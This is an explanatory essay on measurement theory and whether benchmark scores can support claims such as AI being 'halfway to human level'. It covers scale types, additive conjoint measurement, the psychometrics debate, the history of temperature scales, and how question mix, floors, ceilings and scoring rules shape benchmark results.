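# Whether AI capability has a measurable distance to human level

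## What a claim about distance to human level requires

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people by giving both the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Capability is what a system can do, which is broader than its score on any one test. Because scores are numbers, people subtract an old score from a new one and call the result progress, or calculate what fraction of the distance to human level the newest system has covered. Measurement theory, which grew out of physics and psychology, studies when such arithmetic yields a fact about the things measured and when the answer depends only on how someone chose the numbers.

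Claims about distance are common in published work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored models on ten cognitive abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and set 100% at the level of a well-educated adult, which is how they define artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, described GPT-5 on this scoring as past "the halfway mark toward human-level proficiency". A chart that many people know, Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, puts each AI system's initial performance at −100 and human performance at 0, so that a system at −50 has covered half the distance. All of these use one formula, with or without writing it down:

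fraction of the way = (current level − starting level) / (human level − starting level)

The claim that AI is "halfway" to human level is true if the gap already closed equals the gap that remains. These gaps lie in different parts of the scale, so checking the claim requires comparing differences between low levels of capability with differences between high ones. The claim that progress is "speeding up" requires the same kind of comparison, because this year's gain starts from a higher level than last year's. The claim that one system is "twice as capable" as another also requires a zero point, because it compares both systems with a level of no capability. Even a reliable ranking of systems from worst to best can't establish any of these claims, because it doesn't measure the size of the differences between systems.

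### Scale types and permissible transformations

The standard vocabulary for kinds of measurement comes from a dispute in psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation was measurable, and after seven years its members still disagreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, and that which kind applies depends on what one can establish about the objects being measured.

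On an ordinal scale the numbers carry order and nothing else. Mineral hardness is the classic case: one mineral scratches another, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 7 to 8. On an interval scale equal differences stand for equal differences in the thing measured, while the zero and the unit are matters of convention, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so that one length can be double another. (Stevens also had a nominal scale, on which numbers are mere labels, like those on football shirts.)

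Each type of scale has permissible transformations, which are changes to the numbers that preserve everything the scale was built to represent. An ordinal scale permits any increasing function. An interval scale permits only x → ax + b with a positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale permits only x → ax, as in converting inches to centimetres. Counting permits no change, so Luce and Suppes call a count an absolute scale in *Representational Measurement Theory*. Stevens's practical test is that if a scale still serves its purpose after squaring or cubing all its values, it is not an interval scale.

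Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, proposed that a statement is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every permissible transformation of the quantities in it, such as a change of unit. "The mass of the sun is greater than a million" fails this test because its truth depends on the unit. "The sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth" passes because the ratio of the two masses is the same in any unit.

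His other example is closer to AI testing. A psychologist has a test whose scores only rank people. The psychologist divides each score by the person's age and proposes that whoever has the lower quotient has the lower IQ. If a seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, their quotients are 3/7 and 7/12, so the younger child's is lower. But the psychologist could just as well have used 6 instead of 3, because 6 is still below 7. The younger child's quotient would then be 6/7, which is higher than 7/12, even though neither child has changed.

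A claim can be meaningful and still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from the measurement theorist Fred Roberts, in which a man says he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo. His statement is meaningful because it is false whether the weights are in kilograms or pounds.

### Which statements need which scale

| Statement | What it compares | Weakest scale that supports it |
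|---|---|---|
| "A beats B" | the order of two levels | ordinal |
| "The model has passed the threshold" | the order of a level and a fixed point | ordinal |
| "The model is halfway to human level" | the ratio of two differences | interval |
| "Progress is speeding up" | the sizes of two differences over equal times | interval |
| "The rate of progress has doubled" | the ratio of two differences, each divided by time | interval |
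| "A is twice as capable as B" | the ratio of two levels | ratio |
| "Capability doubles every year" | a fixed ratio of levels per year | ratio |

On an interval scale, it is meaningful to say what fraction of the way to human level a system has come, because that fraction is a ratio of differences. Replacing every level x with ax + b leaves the fraction unchanged, since b drops out of each subtraction and a cancels in the division. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140°F and 86°F. But 45°C is halfway from 30°C to 60°C, and the equivalent 113°F is also halfway from 86°F to 140°F. Similarly, Warne (2025), in *Measurement and IQ Score Properties*, treats IQ scores as interval data but denies that a score of 140 represents double the intelligence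 of a score of 70. Stevens was more cautious and put intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones.

An ordinal scale doesn't support claims about rates of progress any more than claims about distance. Suppose the best system scores 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years. The yearly gain doubles, from 10 to 20. If we take logarithms of the scores, which keeps the systems in the same order, the two gains are equal. If we instead replace each score x with −1/x, which also preserves the order, the scores become −0.1, −0.05 and −0.025, and the yearly gain halves.

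"Growing exponentially" means multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Adding a constant destroys that: 10, 20, 40, 80 doubles each year, and 110, 120, 140, 180 does not. So the claim ordinarily needs a ratio scale, and Stevens allowed logarithms only there. Two relatives of the claim get by with less:

- On an interval scale one can still say that each year's gain is twice the last, which holds for both of those series.
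- Stevens later added a logarithmic interval scale, which permits raising all values to a positive power as well as changing the unit. Exponential growth stays exponential on it, but the doubling time has no fixed value. Square the first series and it quadruples every year.

Calling growth in capability "exponential" is meaningless on an ordinal scale, which only ranks scores. For any continuously rising curve, one rescaling that preserves the ranking makes the curve exponential, and another makes it a straight line.

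### How far a fraction can move

If an early system scored 10 on some test, a current model scores 30, and people score 50, the model has covered (30 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 50%, of the distance from the early system to human level. Squaring the scores gives 100, 900 and 2,500, which puts the model at 800/2,400, or 33%. Taking logarithms gives log 3 / log 5, or about 68%. If the scores only rank performance, all three answers are equally valid.

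Rescaling can put the model at any fraction of the way from the start to the human level strictly between 0 and 1, including fractions below 33% or above 68%. Let s be the start, m the model and h the human level, with s < m < h, and let t be the desired fraction. Let f rise in a straight line from 0 at s to t at m, then in another straight line from t at m to 1 at h, and continue at the same slopes beyond those ends. The slopes, t/(m − s) and (1 − t)/(h − m), are both positive, so f is increasing and preserves every ranking. On the new scale, the fraction of the way is (t − 0)/(1 − 0) = t. An ordering therefore determines only that the model lies between the start and the human level.

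Smooth functions can change the percentage as much as a function with a bend placed exactly at the model. Between 10 and 50, the rule ((x − 10)/40)^p sends the model's score of 30 to 0.5^p, which is 90% when p is about 0.15 and 10% when p is about 3.3. Nobody would seriously propose most of these scales, which helps somewhat to narrow the range. Anyone with good reason to think the right scale is a power of the score, somewhere between the logarithm and the square, can report a range of 33% to 68%. But that reason has to come from evidence beyond the ranking.

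ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small games without instructions, uses squaring in its scores. Its official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence. For each level of a game, the scorer divides a human baseline number of moves by the number the AI took, then squares the result. An AI that needs twice the human number of moves would earn 50% on the plain ratio but earns 25% after squaring. The designers square the ratio because they think the plain version gives too much credit to wasteful play and doesn't separate near-human performance enough from clearly worse performance. *VISTA* (2026), a later paper on a system that plays these games, reports the same squared scores.

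This is a sensible reason for a scoring rule, but it does not show that equal steps in the squared score are equal steps in capability. Suppose people finish a level in 10 moves, an early agent in 50 and a later agent in 30. The later agent has closed half the early agent's gap to the human figure when the gap is measured in moves. It has closed 17% of the gap in efficiency, which is human moves divided by agent moves, and 7% of the gap in squared efficiency.

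Rescaling the parts of a benchmark before averaging them can change even the order of two systems. Suppose a benchmark has two equally weighted levels. One agent is half as efficient as people on both, while another reaches 90% of human efficiency on one and scores zero on the other. The first agent ranks higher if the benchmark averages the efficiencies directly (50% to 45%), but lower if it squares them first (25% to 40.5%).

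Fourati rescored GPT-5 on the ten abilities using different averages. The ordinary average is 58% in his calculation (Hendrycks and colleagues have 57%). The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the scores and converts back, is 16%. His preferred measure, an average over a whole family of such means, is 24%. He argues that the ordinary average lets strength in one ability hide failure in another, which seems right as a point about general intelligence. But his figures are no firmer than the ordinary average as measures of distance to human level. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a floor of one millionth. With a floor of 1%, the published ability scores would give a geometric mean of roughly 39%.

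*Measured Inference* lists critics of Stevens's restrictions going back to 1953, along with defenders and a middle position that researchers may compute any statistic, but only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists often got fruitful results from averaging ordinal scores, and he saw little good in banning the practice. The dispute is mostly over which calculations researchers may run on their data. It offers little support for a claim like "halfway to human level", because there the number is the conclusion, and a change of scale can move it anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

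Such a number can still be reported honestly. Dzhafarov shows in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* that one can turn any unambiguous statement that fails the invariance test into one that passes by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of measurement. "Halfway, in squared move efficiency against this baseline" is true or false like any other report of a score. The qualifier has to stay, because a reader who hears only "halfway to human level" will take it as a fact about the machine.

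### Equal units, the right capability, and the human point

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory, and asks for measures with stated scale types and invariance conditions. A stated scale type is necessary for claims about distance, but not sufficient. A claim that AI is some fraction of the way to human level can fail on any of three separate questions.

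A claim that AI has covered some fraction of the distance to human level requires a reason to treat the scale's units as equal, so that a step near the start counts the same as a step of the same size near human level. A pattern in the test results can sometimes provide that reason, and so can a convention that people openly adopt.

A claim about distance to human level requires a scale that measures the capability in question, and good units do not guarantee that. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in a game, and no scale has better units than a count. But the count leaves out the reasoning a model does between moves, and the benchmark's designers call their decision to measure resource use only in moves "opinionated." Someone who cares about cost or elapsed time could accept every count and still deny that the score measures the kind of efficiency that matters.

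A claim about distance to human level must specify which people it uses as the reference, because people differ. ARC-AGI-3 uses the upper-median player among members of the public who finished a level, while Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Choosing a different reference group changes the denominator of the fraction, and therefore the fraction itself, even if nobody disputes the scale's units.

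## How an ordering can become a scale with equal units

A ranking of AI systems does not determine the size of the gaps between them, so claims about distance need further evidence. The representational theory of measurement is the study of what that evidence must be. It grew out of research on utility, the economists' term for how much a person values an outcome. *From Utility Measurement to the Representational Theory of Measurement* traces it to Patrick Suppes's work at Stanford from 1953 to 1957. The standard statement of the theory is *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky.

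In this theory, measurement starts from an empirical structure, which is a set of objects and the observable relations among them, such as "this rod reaches past that one" or "this system solves more of these tasks than that one." To measure is to give each object a number so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the objects. A representation theorem proves that such numbers exist if the observed relations meet certain conditions, or axioms. A uniqueness theorem identifies the permissible transformations, which are the ways the numbers can change and still mirror those relations. These transformations determine the type of scale, which therefore depends on what people have observed.

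A scale with equal units requires more structure than an ordinal scale. For a finite list of systems, an ordinal scale requires only that any two systems be comparable and that the comparisons be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A is at least as capable as C.

### Rods laid end to end

With length, the extra structure comes from joining. Lay rods a and b end to end and they form a longer rod, a∘b. The aim is a function f that gives longer rods larger numbers and also satisfies f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b). Luce and Suppes list the conditions that make this possible:

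- The order and grouping in which one joins rods make no difference.
- If a is at least as long as b, it stays so after one adds the same rod to both.
- Two copies of a rod are longer than one.
- Enough copies of a short rod will reach as far as any long one (the Archimedean condition).
- If a is longer than b, some rod is short enough to join to b without reaching the end of a.

*Theory of Measurement*, an earlier encyclopedia article by Luce and Suppes (1974), describes how to find the number for a rod's length. One rod serves as the unit. If ten copies of rod a, laid end to end, reach past 27 unit rods but not past 28, then a is between 2.7 and 2.8 units long. A hundred copies might narrow that to between 2.73 and 2.74, and the limit of this process is the length of a.

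Length has a ratio scale because only the unit is left to choose. Once the unit rod has a number, a rod that matches three unit rods laid end to end must get three times that number. Squaring the lengths would keep the rods in order but break the addition rule. Rods of length 1 and 2 join to make a rod of length 3, but their squares, 1 and 4, don't add up to 9.

The physicist Norman Campbell argued that measuring an attribute requires an experimental test that it is a quantity, that the only way to test this is by joining objects together, and that psychology has nothing to join. According to Luce and Suppes, the representational theorists agreed that a test is needed and mostly agreed that psychology has nothing to join, but they denied that joining is the only way to test for quantity.

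Nobody has found a suitable way to join capabilities. People combine AI systems by pooling their answers or dividing up the work, but the results don't follow the rules that hold for joining rods. Two copies of a system that always gives the same answer solve no more problems than one copy. Adding the same partner to two systems can also reverse their order. For example, a coding system may be slightly better overall than a mathematics system, but if each is paired with a second coding system, the mathematics system may be in the better team because that team covers both fields. Some quantities do add up, such as the number of letters that several copies can sort in an hour, but this measures output, and higher output doesn't mean the copies can do harder work.

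### Ordered differences

An interval scale can do without joining if people can compare gaps. Suppose that for any two pairs of systems, someone can establish which pair is further apart. Write AB for the gap from A up to B. One condition these comparisons must meet is:

If AB is at least as large as A′B′, and BC is at least as large as B′C′, then AC is at least as large as A′C′.

The condition follows from treating gaps as differences between numbers. If φ gives each system its number, and the gaps from A to B and from B to C are at least as large as those from A′ to B′ and from B′ to C′, then φ(B) − φ(A) ≥ φ(B′) − φ(A′) and φ(C) − φ(B) ≥ φ(C′) − φ(B′). Adding the two inequalities gives φ(C) − φ(A) ≥ φ(C′) − φ(A′). If an observer finds that the gaps from A to B and from B to C are larger than their counterparts, but the gap from A to C is smaller than the gap from A′ to C′, no set of numbers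 can represent those findings.

Luce and Suppes give another condition. If system a's lead over b is at least as large as c's lead over d, then a's lead over c must be at least as large as b's lead over d. Conditions like these, along with some technical ones, produce an interval scale. One can then build a chain of systems with equal gaps between neighbours and count the steps. A system is halfway to human level if it is as many steps from the start of the chain as it is from human level.

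Researchers have to show by observation that the steps are equal, and they have skipped this before. In 1860 the physicist Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation by counting "just noticeable differences", the smallest changes a person can detect, and treating them all as equal. Luce and Suppes object that he established no empirical property to justify this. Treating the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as equal to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be even less justified, because the developer decides when a model gets a new number. For AI, the obvious way to compare gaps is to ask people which advance was bigger, and researchers can check whether these judgments meet the conditions.

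### Additive conjoint measurement

In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to get equal units without comparing gaps directly. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two factors together affect an outcome and researchers can only rank the outcomes. For AI, the outcome could be the success rate on a set of tasks, and the factors would be the system and the tasks' difficulty. The hypothesis is that each system can be given a number for ability, and each set of tasks a number for easiness (difficulty with the sign reversed), so that the success rate always rises with the sum of the two.

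Only the order of the success rates matters here, so squaring them or taking logarithms would change nothing. The hypothesis first requires what Luce and Suppes call independence: the systems must come in the same order on every set of tasks, and the tasks in the same order for every system. These invented results for three systems satisfy it:

| System | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
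| A | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The hypothesis also requires double cancellation. If A does at least as well on medium tasks as B does on hard ones, then switching from hard to medium tasks makes up for the ability gap between A and B. If B does at least as well on easy tasks as C does on medium ones, then switching from medium to easy makes up for the gap between B and C. Switching from hard to easy must therefore make up for the gap between A and C, so A must do at least as well on easy tasks as C does on hard ones.

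If a, b and c stand for the abilities, and "hard", "medium" and "easy" for the easiness of the tasks, the two premises are a + medium ≥ b + hard and b + easy ≥ c + medium. Adding them and cancelling b and "medium" from both sides gives a + easy ≥ c + hard. The table passes this test because both premises hold (30% is above 20%, and 80% is above 70%) and so does the conclusion (60% is above 40%). If the abilities are 0, 2 and 4 and the easiness values are 0, 3 and 6, the nine sums are in the same order as the nine success rates.

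Now exchange two entries, A's rate on easy tasks and C's rate on hard ones:

| System | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 90% |

Both premises still hold, but A's 40% on easy tasks is now below C's 60% on hard ones. No combination of ability and easiness values can produce this order, even though C still beats B and B beats A on every set of tasks. Results like these could arise if C had a tool, such as a calculator, that removed most of the difficulty of the hard tasks.

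Sometimes a premise is false, and the condition then rules nothing out. The psychologist Joel Michell of the University of Sydney argued in *Some problems in testing the double cancellation condition in conjoint measurement* (1988) that such cases still count in favour of additivity when the table is complete.

A small table can pass and still leave the distances almost entirely undetermined. If the tasks in the passing table have easiness values of 0, 19 and 38, then abilities of 0, 2 and 20 for A, B and C reproduce the order of all nine cells, and so do abilities of 0, 18 and 20. B is 10% of the way from A to C in the first case and 90% in the second. To narrow this range, researchers need many sets of tasks, finely graded in difficulty, so that they can match gaps in ability against smaller and smaller steps in difficulty. The theorem assumes that such matches are always available. If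 they are, and the other conditions hold, the ability scale is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

Even then, the equal units depend on choosing to add the two factors. Luce and Suppes point out that we can exponentiate both sets of numbers and multiply them instead, and fit the same observations just as well. If we replace abilities of 0, 2 and 4 with powers of two, they become 1, 4 and 16, and B moves from 50% of the way between the lowest and highest abilities to 20%. Physicists usually choose the product, as when they write mass as volume times density, because they can join volumes and join masses, and the product agrees with the scales that joining produces. Nobody can join abilities, so the conjoint data alone give no reason to prefer the sum.

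AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to run these tests because they can give a fixed model the same task hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. Sampling error can still make a table pass or fail by chance. The software in *ConjointChecks* (Domingue, 2024) is meant to address this problem by checking independence and double cancellation in right-or-wrong answers that contain error.

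### Michell's objection and the replies

Psychometricians, who build tests of mental traits, have mostly not run such checks. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, divided measurement into two tasks. The scientific task is to show that an attribute is quantitative, and the instrumental task is to build a procedure for estimating how much of it there is. He argued that psychologists skip the scientific task, and that Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule hides the need for it.

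Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, repeated the charge in stronger terms. He called a science pathological when its mainstream accepts a hypothesis as true without seriously trying to test it and without recognising that it has done so. In *Thorndike's Credo* he traced the habit to a slogan from 1918, that whatever exists "exists in some amount and can be measured." It is a mistake to infer that any attribute with an order must also be quantitative. An attribute could have levels, each higher than the last, with no fact about how far apart they are.

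Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, conceded part of this criticism. They agreed that classical test theory, which treats a person's score as a true score plus error, is close to untestable, and that psychologists too often add up answers and call the total a measurement. But they defended item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a latent trait (an unobserved quantity) and on features of the question. Psychometricians regularly test these models against data and often reject them. The tests cover several assumptions at once, including that the trait is quantitative, that only one trait matters, and that the curve linking trait to success has the right shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh see this as normal, since scientists never test a hypothesis entirely on its own. They add that the Rasch model, the simplest of these models,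 is a version of additive conjoint measurement that allows for error.

They also deny that real quantities must pass double cancellation. A question might mislead very intelligent people by suggesting a more complicated answer than the tester had in mind. It could then be harder than another question for them but easier for everyone else, which would break additivity even if intelligence were perfectly quantitative.

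Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that psychometricians never attribute a model's bad fit to the trait not being quantitative. He surveyed six textbooks and found no mention of the possibility. He also pointed to cases where a good fit proves little. In his own earlier experiment, a demanding model fitted a set of attitude statements almost perfectly, even though he had designed them to have only an order.

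His other argument applies to claims about distance. If a system always solves tasks below its ability and never solves tasks above it, its results show only which tasks it can do, which is ordinal information. All the information about the size of gaps comes from irregular successes and failures near the limit, together with an assumption about how those irregularities are distributed. Michell concluded that psychometricians derive their measures from the shape of error, which is what they know least about.

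Borsboom and Mellenbergh make a good case that psychometrics is a working science. This is less help to someone asking whether AI is halfway to human level, because that claim depends on the spacing alone, and a joint test of several assumptions may give the spacing little support of its own. Another reply is that a quantity is justified if it predicts well. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) say that signal detection theory, a model of how people tell signals from noise, has justified its scales in this way across many kinds of judgment. But they warn that prediction isn't enough. For example, the number of Beach Boys records a person has bought would predict arthritis because it correlates with age, but nobody would call it a measure of health.

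Both sides of the dispute object to adding up raw scores without justification. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise criticizes AI leaderboards for routinely treating ordinal ratings as if their steps were equal. More data cannot fix that error, because the error is in how the data are modeled.

### How temperature got equal degrees

Temperature once had the same problem, and Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists solved it. Early thermometer makers marked the level of the liquid at two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the space between them evenly. Each degree then stood for the same amount of expansion in the liquid, but not necessarily the same change in temperature. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air agreed at the fixed points but disagreed in between.

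A thermometer based on the volume of water would disagree widely with the modern scale. Between 0°C and 50°C, water goes through only about 28% of its total expansion between freezing and boiling, so the thermometer would read about 28 degrees at 50°C. Near freezing it would even get the order of temperatures wrong, because water shrinks as it warms from 0°C to 4°C.

Nobody could check the fluids against the true temperature, because thermometers were the only way to measure it. Pedersen and colleagues call this the problem of coordination, and say that scientists solve it by repeatedly testing theory, instruments and evidence against each other. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water and found that mercury thermometers read closest to the calculated average. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which he could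 not verify without a thermometer he already trusted.

In the 1840s Victor Regnault tried a test that needed less theory, checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass did not, while air thermometers agreed much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without relying on any particular fluid. In the definition he settled on in 1854, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour. They used the results to correct gas thermometers, which produced a ratio scale with a true zero.

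AI evaluation is closer to De Luc's position than to Kelvin's. It has many instruments, and they often agree better on order than on spacing. *Rating the Raters* (2026) gives a small example from outside capability testing. It compares a hate speech scale fitted to language models' ratings with one fitted to people's ratings. The two scales put online comments in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but placed some of the rating questions at different points. Reporting benchmark results as if they were capabilities is like defining temperature as the height of the mercury, and most AI researchers do this, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

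Regnault's test would be fairly easy to copy. Researchers could build two benchmarks to the same design and check whether both space the same systems in the same way. A match would show that the instrument is consistent, but not that its units represent equal amounts of capability. Different instruments can also agree while measuring different things. Pedersen and colleagues give the example of stacks of identical blocks, whose weight on a balance rises in a straight line with their height on a ruler.

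Kelvin's step is the hard one to copy because it relied on thermodynamics, a theory that relates temperature to heat and work, which have additive units of their own. AI researchers can also measure quantities such as computing power and working time in additive units, but they have no comparable theory of how capability depends on these quantities. Capability may also turn out to be several things, in which case no single scale would measure it.

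A scale with better units may measure a different property, as happened with hardness. The scratch test only ranks materials, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention later methods that put hardness on ratio scales. Those methods measure how well a material resists denting, which is related to how well it resists scratching but not the same.

### Perrier's programme

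Perrier, who called in 2025 for stated scale types, also sketches a measurement theory for AI. It would combine the representational theory with the mathematics of probability, the calibration methods of physical science and the statistical models of psychometrics. It would divide an AI system into five layers, from hardware up to behaviour in society, because power use and deception require different methods. He suggests additive conjoint measurement for trade-offs such as performance against efficiency.

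His most usable proposal is that every measurement claim should come with four declarations: the objects and relations observed, the numbers used, the mapping between them, and the transformations that leave the claim's meaning unchanged. The first three are easy for "this model is halfway to human level on this benchmark", since the objects are systems and people, the numbers are percentages, and the mapping is the scoring rule. The fourth requires evidence that, when the claim is about capability, only changes to the zero point and the unit leave its meaning unchanged.

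Perrier's programme is still an outline. He proves no representation theorem for capability, tests no axiom on data, and leaves the fuller treatment to later work. His table of scale types lists leaderboards as ordinal and gives a "hypothetical" capability score from an item response model as the example of an interval scale. It lists ratio scales only for quantities such as training time, energy use and the number of parameters. He also accepts that one system may excel at some tasks and lag at others, in which case there might not even be a single ordering of systems by capability.

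## Percentage scores on benchmarks

Most claims about AI's distance to human level start from a percentage score on a benchmark. Percentages measure correct answers well. A system that scores 40% got twice as many questions right as one that scores 20%, and a system that scores zero got none right. But neither the ratio nor the zero applies to the underlying ability. A pupil who gets 80% on a spelling test isn't twice as good at spelling as one who gets 40%, and someone who scores zero on a calculus exam may still know plenty of arithmetic.

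### From a score to a capability

In an August 2026 essay, Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, divided the inference from benchmark score to capability into two steps. The first goes from the score to the skill tested, such as solving a certain kind of mathematics problem, and the second from that skill to the capability people care about, such as doing mathematical research. If higher scores usually go with more skill, and more skill usually goes with more capability, then the higher scorer is probably the more capable system. But the gaps between scores reflect the relative sizes of the gaps in capability only if both relationships are nearly exact and scores rise linearly with capability.

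Suppose an early system has a capability of 0 and a human expert has a capability of 1. If skill at the test problems is the square of capability, and the score equals skill, a system with a capability of 0.5 will score 25%. If the score were instead the square root of skill, the two distortions would happen to cancel and the system would score 50%.

Lewis illustrates the second step with football. Sprint times have a true zero and equal units, and speed helps a footballer, but nobody thinks footballing ability rises linearly with speed.

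### How the choice of questions sets the spacing

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2026) describes how a benchmark's scale depends on its mix of tasks. A typical benchmark contains varied tasks and is scored by the fraction completed. Whoever compiles it decides how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty. As a result, a small gain in capability across difficulty levels with many tasks can raise the score more than a large gain across levels with few.

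Suppose two tests of 100 questions draw on the same pool of easy, medium and hard questions in different proportions. Test A has 70 easy, 20 medium and 10 hard questions, while test B has 10 easy, 20 medium and 70 hard.

| System | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Solves only the easy questions | 70% | 10% |
| Solves the easy and medium questions | 90% | 30% |
| Expert who solves everything | 100% | 100% |

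Both tests put the systems in the same order, but the distances between them differ. The system that solves everything except the hard questions is 90% of the way from zero to the expert's score on test A and 30% of the way on test B. If the three rows were the best systems of three successive years, progress would seem to slow down on test A (gains of 20 and then 10 points) and speed up on test B (gains of 20 and then 70).

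More generally, if a system solves every question below its ability θ and none above it, its score is F(θ), the share of questions easier than θ. The designer sets F by choosing the questions. With finely graded questions, F can follow any increasing curve, and these are the same curves by which an ordinal scale can be redrawn without changing the order it records. A bigger test in the same proportions gives the same scores, so with 7,000 easy, 2,000 medium and 1,000 hard questions, the middle system would still score 90%.

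Depending on the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 appears to be no advance on GPT-5.6, a slight one or an enormous one. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, and 95.0% for GPT-6, from September. On ARC-AGI-3, with the standard test setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both models 61 on an index that combines many tests.

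Even on one benchmark, a jump in score is hard to interpret. A gain of 20 points on a set of 300 problems means the model solved 60 more problems. It may have improved broadly or, as Vaintrob points out, it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems all needed. She concludes that such scores can loosely rank models and track milestones, but can't measure a "fraction of the way to AGI".

### Floors and ceilings

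Every test distinguishes between systems only within a certain range of difficulty. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the grid puzzles, treats scores below 5% as mostly noise. In May 2025 all the leading models scored below that. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both scored 3.0%, though they scored 34.5% and 53.0% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. Even the ranking can be unreliable at such low scores. Icecuber, a program from a 2020 competition, beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on ARC-AGI-2 (1.6% to 0.9%) but lost to it on ARC-AGI-1 (17.0% to 21.2%).

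On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing earns 25% on average, so a score of 62.5% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November both scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but on the newer ARC-AGI-2 they scored 89.2% and 95.8% respectively. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 have so little room to rise that they would look flat whether AI progress had stalled or doubled in speed.

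Designers don't always know the highest achievable score on a benchmark. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Until then, a perfect mathematician could have lost marks for correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to cap scores at 100% however few moves a system needs, so the total score can't show how far a system has surpassed people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

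### Scoring rules and "emergent abilities"

The scoring rule can change the spacing between scores as much as the choice of questions can. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^50.

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
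| 0.90 | 5 | about 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | about 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | about 61% |

A system whose accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.95 has come half the way to perfection in steps, but only about 7% of the way in finished tasks. Which measure matters depends on how the system is used. If a person checks the work and fixes each mistake, the number of mistakes is a fair guide to how much work that person has to do, but if nobody checks it, only finished tasks count.

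This arithmetic was behind a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-step reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises these as abilities that are absent from smaller models and appear abruptly past some threshold of size or computing power. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". Exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, produced sharp jumps, but the curves were mostly smooth when Schaeffer and his colleagues scored the same models by the probability of each correct piece of the answer.

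Small samples make such jumps look even sharper. A system with a 0.5% chance of completing the 50-step task has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 out of 100 attempts, so its steady improvement up to that point may look like no ability at all.

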